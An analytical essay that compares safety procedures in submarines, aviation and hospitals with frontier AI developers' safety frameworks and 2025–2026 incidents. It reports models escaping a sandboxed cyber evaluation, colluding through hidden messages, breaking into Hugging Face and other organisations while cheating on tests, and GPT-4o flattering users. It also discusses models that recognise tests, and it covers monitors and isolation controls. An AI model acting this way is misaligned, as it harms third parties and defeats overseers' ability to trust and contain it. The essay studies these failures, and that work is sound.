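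The dates also can't show what caused any improvement. After the Thresher sank, the Navy introduced a better system for blowing the ballast tanks and levers that let the crew close seawater valves from a central panel. These changes could have prevented losses even if the records had been worse and the audits weaker. SUBSAFE's defenders can reply that the programme made sure the new equipment was installed on every certified submarine and kept working.

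The loss of the Scorpion is weak evidence for SUBSAFE, even though the one submarine that missed its inspections was the one that sank. The most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover weapons, so certification might not have saved it. The case also shows a drawback of the programme, whose demand for high-quality components had made critical parts scarce when the Navy was under pressure to shorten overhauls.

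The better evidence comes from a collision in 2005. The USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, which killed one crew member and injured several others. The bow was badly damaged, but the hull did not flood, the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE was meant to protect the hull and that emergency system, not to prevent collisions. One accident can't show that an ordinary, well-built submarine would have sunk, and Leveson relies partly on information from Navy insiders who are proud of the programme. Still, the collision tested the programme far more directly than a low injury rate tests the safety of an oil well.

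### Does structure come before culture?

SUBSAFE's staff give some of the credit to their culture, which they describe as "chronic uneasiness". Ted Baker, chair of England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), argues that such a culture has to start with structure. In a June 2026 HSSIB blog post, he writes that major inquiries into patient safety have called for cultural change for thirty years, and the same failures have recurred. He thinks telling people to change doesn't work, because their behaviour is a reasonable response to the conditions they work in.

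Suppose a nurse reports twice that her ward is dangerously short of staff. The first time she hears nothing, and the second time she gets a reputation for complaining. She will probably stop reporting. A poster encouraging her to speak up won't help, but a system that requires a named director to respond to her report might. Baker says that hospitals appoint people to encourage staff to speak up, but their risk management systems do not consistently act on what staff say.

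He wants the law to require hospitals to have safety management systems with four connected parts: a policy that names the senior people responsible, a process for finding and controlling hazards, checks on whether the controls work, and work to promote learning. He describes the checks as an active search for evidence that something is wrong. He also wants to separate learning from punishment. If a hospital's results look somewhat worse than expected, staff should be able to discuss the reasons without immediate sanctions, while much worse results should lead to formal accountability. Using one process for both learning and punishment gives hospitals a reason to explain bad figures away.

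Baker's account of why staff stay silent is convincing, but his evidence for putting structure before culture is weak. He gives no data and relies on his experience of visiting hundreds of health service organizations as England's chief inspector of hospitals. He says that those with the strongest safety cultures had clear accountability and leaders who asked hard questions instead of seeking reassurance. Asking hard questions sounds more like culture than structure, so the two are hard to separate in his own examples. Good leaders may also have built the good structures he saw.

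The Nimrod's mandatory safety case and independent adviser both failed, though Baker could fairly answer that the ministry had also abolished other safeguards. The example is therefore evidence against relying on formal structure alone, but weaker evidence against giving formal roles real authority.

### Conditions the cases share

The successful cases differ in how much freedom workers have. NUMMI's workers wrote their own methods, while a submarine welder has to use a qualified procedure. The difference makes sense, because a car worker can test a new way to fit a seat on the job, but a new kind of weld that fails at test depth could be disastrous. The cases still have several conditions in common.

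People in the SUBSAFE programme know what its procedures are for. Everyone who works on it at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, has annual training, and the programme's yearly meetings include a video about the Thresher. When visitors from NASA once asked a randomly chosen machinist's mate about the programme, the mate explained it correctly. Adler and Borys call this internal transparency, and SUBSAFE has it despite allowing very little flexibility.

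Formal procedure makes systems safer when its evidence comes from the work itself. Testing a joint can reveal a defect, but a signature on a plan may show only that somebody received it. Someone with no deadline of their own to meet must also have the authority to stop the work if the evidence calls for it. Independence alone is not enough, as QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case showed.

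Lastly, formal procedures make systems safer when problems lead to changes in the work or the rules. SUBSAFE requires facilities to report significant problems to headquarters within 24 hours, along with the apparent causes and what they have done in response. Its directors meet twice a year to consider improvements to the programme. At NUMMI, a worker's departure from the standard method could lead to a better one. A Take 5 card that a worker puts back in the truck doesn't change the work or the rules.

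Exceptions can undermine formal procedure. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups, and more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved. They do not think NASA could have refused every waiver, because engineers did not fully understand the technology and waiting until they did would have grounded the shuttle. SUBSAFE had an easier task in this respect, because engineers know what happens when seawater enters a submarine and can test a joint before the submarine dives. A programme for a poorly understood hazard can still require independent review and the authority to stop, but not evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

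A company can use these conditions to examine its procedures one at a time. The tank-entry permit is worth keeping if the crew knows why the air in the tank can kill them, the meter works, the person at the hatch can refuse entry and a bad reading changes the job. The 26-page method statement for spraying weeds probably isn't worth keeping. The conditions are only a reasonable guide, because they come from a few cases that people studied because they were successful. Researchers would also need to look for organizations that met the same conditions and had a disaster anyway.

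## What frontier AI developers have formalized

The companies that train the most capable AI models understand their main hazards less well than the US Navy understands flooding, and their formal safety procedures are only about three years old. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that specifies which safeguards its models require if they have certain dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

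### From threshold to incident report

If Anthropic trains a model that is much better at biology than its predecessors, the company first compares it with the thresholds in its framework. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Another threshold covers models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage.

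The last threshold covers models that automate research. For AI research, Anthropic's definition is that a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If progress used to multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by 81 a year.

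Staff then test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. A capability test might measure how much the model helps a novice with a laboratory task, while an alignment test might check whether it tries to deceive users. The results aren't always clear. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

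If a biology model could help people make weapons, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), security against theft of the model, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI trains frontier models in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Once employees and customers use a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

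The next step is approving the model. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

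OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved in reviewing the company's decisions. A board committee oversees those decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule that corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

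Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. At least 200 employees receive the complete version, so people who know the work can check what the company tells the public.

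Outside evaluation is less firmly established. Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. A separate outside review, held about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without assessing whether its conclusions were right. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described reported talks in September 2026 about the two companies testing each other's commercial models, but they had not announced an agreement.

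Monitoring continues once people start using a model. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses in which they operate tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried a model trained for long tasks and found failures that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI, it then paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. At Anthropic, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports.

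### How much paperwork there is

Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. The first lasted almost 13 months, while the latest five appeared within 19 weeks. Frequent revision can be a good sign by the standard of Hale and Borys, who want companies to keep correcting their rules. But in a typical year the policy also requires Anthropic to produce two to four Risk Reports, update a public roadmap of safety goals, commission the procedural review and report to the board on breaches four times. Anthropic also writes system cards and separate analyses of unusually capable models.

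Legal requirements also add documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that uses legal definitions of risk and explains how the company's practices fit requirements in California and the European Union. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures. Separate documents prevent legal details from obscuring those measures, but could require staff to describe the same safeguard several times, a duplication similar to the contractors' overlapping site inductions.

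Length alone does not show whether a system card is cluttered, though it is easy to measure. A card that grew from 50 pages to 200 could contain the results of thirty useful new tests, or could make one alarming result hard to find among thirty reassuring ones. A short card could omit that result altogether. A fair comparison of length would count appendices consistently and allow for cards that cover two models. It would also consider how many people the company employs, since a hundred extra pages are a bigger burden for a small safety team.

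### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what the company promises. Under earlier versions, if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions in detail.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
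|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would stop training and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable | Anthropic dropped this commitment |
| Future safeguards | The policy set requirements for two levels beyond current capabilities | It covers only the next level, and the strongest security measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
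| Safety goals | Goals followed from the required safeguards | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap lists specific but non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Anthropic had no regular report on overall risk | Risk Reports cover public models and some internal ones |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. Under the current version of its policy, it would still delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

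Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons in a personal post, Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic could not build the next safeguards, which would have to resist government-backed attackers, in the time available unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

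He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Some of his complaints closely resemble the clutter critique. He worries that policies like this one can divert safety staff from their most important work to compliance, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording without serving its purpose. He thinks the old policy may have drawn attention to a few measures against model theft and away from many small improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

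He is well placed to know this, but he is also defending his own project, since he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He does credit the old policy with a partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something very much like it, because the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities.

### Decluttering or the loss of a control?

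Some of the deleted requirements probably were clutter. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, so no one could have checked whether it met them. Deadlines had also caused trouble. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The extension may have been sensible, but because Anthropic made it after missing the deadline, it needed a better reason than convenience.

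The rewrite doesn't seem to have reduced paperwork, because Anthropic added the Risk Reports and the roadmap. It is more like replacing an overcomplicated permit with one that people might find more useful.

The pause pledge, by contrast, took hardly any time to maintain, and it was the policy's closest equivalent to SUBSAFE's power to keep an uncertified submarine from sailing. But it was a weak control, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and the company could rewrite the policy at any time. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

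Still, Karnofsky's own account suggests that the pledge had some force. People would have felt little pressure to keep a model below a threshold if they had expected nothing to happen when it crossed. The pressure also distorted the assessment the control depended on, much as a bonus for a low injury rate discourages people from reporting injuries. A company can deal with this by reducing the consequences of a bad result, as Anthropic mainly did, or by having someone else do the assessment, as SUBSAFE does by giving the decision to people who are not responsible for the schedule.

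An independent assessor would not have solved Anthropic's problem with competitors. Anthropic also says that no well-established organizations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create such organizations, and that until they exist it will largely be "grading its own homework".

Other critics focus on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another calls the change a broken promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but decided that admitting the company's constraints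 was better than keeping a commitment it would not follow.

The rewrite reduced clutter by removing vague and possibly unachievable requirements, but it also removed a control, the public presumption that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom does not replace the pledge, because any company can stop its own work.

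### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic now prefers a report that describes the risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky contrasts this with a safety case, which is meant to show that a company has met a standard. Haddon-Cave had a similar concern when he proposed renaming the military's safety cases "Risk Cases". But OpenAI has moved towards safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use them to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still described the debate about such cases as "nascent".

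OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier than usual. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training of a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Waiting until release would be too late if a model could do damage during training or testing, a danger OpenAI took more seriously after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

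The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, gives some of the details:

- **Vetoes:** several senior people, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can stop the training.
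- **Accountability:** the managers responsible for a training run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.
- **Automatic pauses:** training stops if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time.
- **Tracing:** if a model proves to be misaligned, staff can find out where the company used it to produce training data or grade other models, and remove its influence if necessary.

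With individual vetoes, one worried reviewer does not have to persuade the others. But a head of research who wants the run to finish is not independent, so much depends on whether the head of safety can use the veto without suffering for it. Performance reviews could make managers more careful or give them a reason to play down incidents.

The automatic pause is the most promising of these measures, because it works even if everyone hesitates. It could still become surface compliance if staff acknowledged alerts without investigating them. Tracing would make people look for other places where the same fault might matter, which the Nimrod team neglected to do when a duct ruptured on another aircraft.

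OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before. On 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. That suggests the process can affect the release schedule, though a delay doesn't show that the arguments in a safety case are sound.

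### The four kinds of safety work

Rae and Provan's classification of safety work by purpose also fits these activities, provided its "physical" category includes changes to software and computing systems, since those are a model's working environment.

| Kind | Activities at AI developers | How they could reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Publishing industry-wide recommendations and statements of safety goals | A public goal may persuade managers to pay for the work |
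| Demonstrated | System cards, Risk Reports, outside reviews | Writing or reviewing them may reveal a weak safeguard |
| Administrative | Thresholds, scheduled tests, sign-off, compliance reviews, incident records | A test result or a missing signature may stop a release |
| Physical | Classifiers, isolated computing environments, changes to a model's training, automatic pauses | They change what a model does or what it can reach |

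Most of the documents are demonstrated or administrative safety work, but some influence physical safeguards. Karnofsky worked on a report explaining why Anthropic believed it met the ASL-3 standard. He says collecting the information showed where the safeguards were weakest. Later, when colleagues wanted to relax a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes how a document could make a model safer.

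### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

AI developers have no equivalent of the injury rate. They avoid one misleading number, but they also have a harder time learning whether a safeguard prevented anything. A builder who fits guardrails can at least count falls over several years. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that, even after a large randomized trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

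AI researchers also help design the tests and safeguards they use, whereas construction workers often receive their procedures from an office that knows little about the job. The researchers' rules may therefore fit the work better. But the researchers may also share their employer's ambitions, and the company can change a rule that gets in the way. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Besides the difficulty of removing bad rules, which is the usual problem in older industries, a voluntary framework carries the danger that a company can remove good rules too easily.

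The speed of AI development affects which safety documents and procedures accumulate. The Nimrod flew for decades, and its safety case took about four years. A similar effort for an AI model might describe a system that the company had already replaced. Old system cards need little upkeep, so they do not burden staff as an old site procedure does. However, templates, approval steps and standard tests can survive from one model to the next, even if the new model works differently. Evidence from earlier models may not apply to the new one; OpenAI's tests, for example, missed failures in its long-running model because those failures were new.

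Perhaps the most important difference is that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Construction crews also behave differently when an inspector arrives, but testing the air in a storage tank doesn't change whether it is safe to breathe.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken the evidence. A developer tests a model that is equally likely to be safe, openly faulty or test-aware. A safe model never misbehaves, and an openly faulty model misbehaves in 1% of tasks. A test-aware model has the same fault, but it recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in them. The chance of behaving well in all 500 independent tests is 100% for the safe model, 0.7% for the openly faulty one and 78% for the test-aware one. After 500 clean results, the developer could almost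 rule out an openly faulty model, but the probability that the model is test-aware would have risen from 33% to 44%.

More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. The developer could learn more from tests that the model cannot easily distinguish from real work, or by monitoring the real work. OpenAI also examines a model's written reasoning, which may reveal an intention to cheat. This works only as long as the model writes such intentions down, so OpenAI tests how reliably its monitors detect bad behaviour before relying on them.

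## What the critique predicts for AI developers and what the record shows

If safety clutter affects AI developers the way it affects construction firms, research on older industries suggests five patterns that should appear in the developers' record in 2025 and 2026. These predictions are inferences, because the research was about other kinds of company.

1. After an incident, companies add reviews more readily than they change technical controls.
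2. Formal measurements outrank experts' unease.
3. Safety documents describe a set-up that differs from the real one.
4. Formal review seldom stops a release.
5. AI writes documents faster than people can read them.

Most safety failures at these young companies could also be explained by too little formal process, since a missing check can lead to the same accident as one done only as a formality. A case supports the critique if somebody was responsible for the check that would have caught the problem and signed it off without looking, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod reports. If nobody had that job, the case supports the rival explanation.

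Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own posts about their failures. The developers know more than anyone else about what happened, but they choose what to publish.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other.

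OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained access to three organizations' real systems. The earliest case dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and they mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one continued.

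### Reviews and repairs

Accident investigations in older industries usually create more work for people, such as another form or approval. Sorting the measures the AI developers announced into technical and administrative ones can show whether they responded the same way. A technical measure here is one that changes what a model does or can reach, or automatically detects or stops what it does. An administrative measure requires people to test, review, approve or rate something.

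The table sorts the measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Astra was OpenAI's next major model. The table leaves out temporary pauses and the security work Anthropic did before July.

| Company | Technical measures | Administrative measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment | A planned independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI |
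| | A similar classifier for higher-risk training | Rules for outside organizations that test its models |
| | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Manual review before some training resumes |
| | Using models to look for weaknesses in the isolation, then patching them | Stricter criteria for dismissing a warning |
| | Wider monitoring of AI agents inside the company | |
| | Controls, still in development, to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | |
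| OpenAI | Better isolation and network controls for training | Stricter requirements before large training runs restart |
| | Wider monitoring of training | New rounds of attacks on the safeguards by testers |
| | More training to stay within authorized limits | A shared industry rating for ways around safeguards |
| | Training to refuse harmful hacking requests | New tests of whether a model breaks rules to finish a task |
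| | Broader refusals for high-risk accounts | |
| | Misuse monitoring that takes in more of a high-risk user's activity | |
| | Monitoring of customers' tasks that can stop them automatically | |
| | Limits on who can use the most advanced hacking abilities | |

By this count, 14 of the 22 measures are technical. Someone else might split or merge the measures differently, and a few belong partly in both columns. For example, Anthropic's rules for outside testers are administrative, but they require testers to use an isolated environment and a monitor that ends the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Still, only a very strained reading would make paperwork the majority, so this evidence counts against the prediction.

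This evidence is weaker than a full list of changes would be, because both companies were writing for a worried public, and stronger containment of the model is more reassuring than a new approval step. Other sources show that OpenAI's administrative response was larger than *Path to Astra* suggests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promises severity levels for misbehaviour, a protocol for escalating it, a clearer list of the teams that must respond and clearer rules about who can stop a run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

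Neither post announces the removal of a review or approval step, so requirements could still accumulate as they do elsewhere. But a company would be unlikely to remove such steps a month after its models had attacked another company.

Technical measures may also fail to address the cause of an incident. Stronger isolation, for example, makes it harder for a model to escape but doesn't remove the cause of the attempt. The Decoder reports that METR has argued investigators should ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

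Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments can teach models to cheat. An environment is the combination of task, tools and scoring rules that a model practises on, and it is flawed if a model can score well by cheating or can't score well without cheating. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports the suspicion, though it involved much heavier exposure to flawed environments than a normal training run would.

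Anthropic had already tried to deal with such environments in the spring, largely by administrative means. It froze all changes to them for about a month, required them to meet a common specification and made staff re-certify every repaired environment before a model could train on it. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. The review had many features of a bureaucratic process, and it changed what the models learned.

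The rival explanation also predicts that companies will add procedures after an incident, because they will have discovered which ones they lacked. OpenAI's rules about who can stop a run seem to be an example. The critique would predict that people will soon follow the new rules without thinking, but it is too early to know whether they will.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward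 signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

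This is the closest match to any of the five predictions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the experts on the basis of automated tests and user trials. Managers on the Norwegian railways similarly did not react to a specialist's worries about one line, although they had no favourable test results to weigh against those worries.

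The rival explanation fits almost as well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats this gap as a sign that the company released the update prematurely. OpenAI also says that its reviews of general behaviour were "less robust and formalized" than its reviews of recognized safety risks. An expert's bad feeling about the model's personality could not block a launch the way a bad result on one of the main safety tests could. OpenAI favoured its measurements over its experts' judgment partly because the formal process measured the wrong things and gave the experts no power to stop the launch.

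The experts' warning was also vaguer than it sounds in retrospect. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. A vague warning is hard to act on, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Then only about 31% of the updates that make them uneasy are harmful. That is too low to justify cancelling every such update, but high enough to justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers.

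OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. This change would make sense under either explanation, since it adds a formal rule meant to give informal judgement more weight.

Expert judgement did count in August 2026, when OpenAI assessed how dangerous Astra's hacking abilities were. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that test results "in addition to expert assessments" led to the conclusion that the model might have reached the framework's highest level, Critical. For the final decision, experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. But the expert assessments and the test results agreed, so the case can't show what OpenAI would have done if the scores had been reassuring and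 the expert assessments had not.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, and says neither company knew about the error until July. This is a clear example of a written description that doesn't match the real set-up, like a tank-entry permit on which someone has recorded good air without using the meter.

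According to the critique, such gaps arise when people complete a check on paper and then trust the paper. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened. Anthropic says it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence, and had no process for verifying that the environment was sealed. It now requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This case therefore supports the rival explanation, that a necessary check was missing.

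Checking whether the environment was sealed would have revealed the problem before the first run, and reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards was a poor substitute. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the transcripts later. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

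The office of US Representative Casar pressed this point in a letter to Anthropic. The earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls the review proactive, and it did find the incidents before the victims complained, but only after OpenAI's disclosure had given it a reason to look.

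OpenAI's case is more complicated because the company had tested its environment. The models got out by using flaws that nobody had known about. Three outside investigators examined the models' behaviour: Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. (An agent here is one running copy of a model, working on its own task.)

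The escape alone is weak evidence for either explanation, because an unknown flaw can defeat a careful company. OpenAI's response to the warnings is more informative. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorized message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to one of the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After a more serious alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

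Some of OpenAI's staff had evidence that the isolation was failing, while others kept running tests that depended on it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. This fits structural secrecy, a concept Dekker took from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, because one department knew about a hazard and another had the authority to act on it. But the rival explanation would also predict it, because OpenAI had no clear rule about which observations staff had to pass on, or to whom.

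OpenAI already had monitors for its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. This favours the rival explanation, because monitors that weren't running could not have become a box-ticking exercise. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

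The outside investigation can't show why staff let the tests continue. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, and the company could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, these redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about the organization around them.

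A less publicized failure may match the prediction better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers among Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months after the company introduced them. Anyone who knew about the classifiers could easily have assumed that they covered contractors too. But Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly in its August Risk Report, a document that a critic might have dismissed as paperwork.

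### Pauses, a release and a shelved model

If the critique is right, companies will find ways to complete safety reviews without disrupting their schedules. The GPT-4o launch is some evidence for this, but the events of 2026 mostly count against it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also estimated that monitoring its models uses about a fifth as much computing power as running them, which suggests the monitoring is not just for show.

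An accident prompted that pause, so it is weak evidence that a formal review can stop anything. OpenAI's Astra model is a better test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, which the Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements had to stop. The written threshold changed what the company did while its competitors were also releasing more capable models.

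The slowdown was short. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that most users could not use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A critic could still say that the company crossed its own highest threshold, declared its own safeguards sufficient and shipped the model within a month. But a company that wanted only the appearance of safety would probably not have accepted so many complaints from customers.

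It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round the hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did, though this result can't rule out occasional attacks by Astra.

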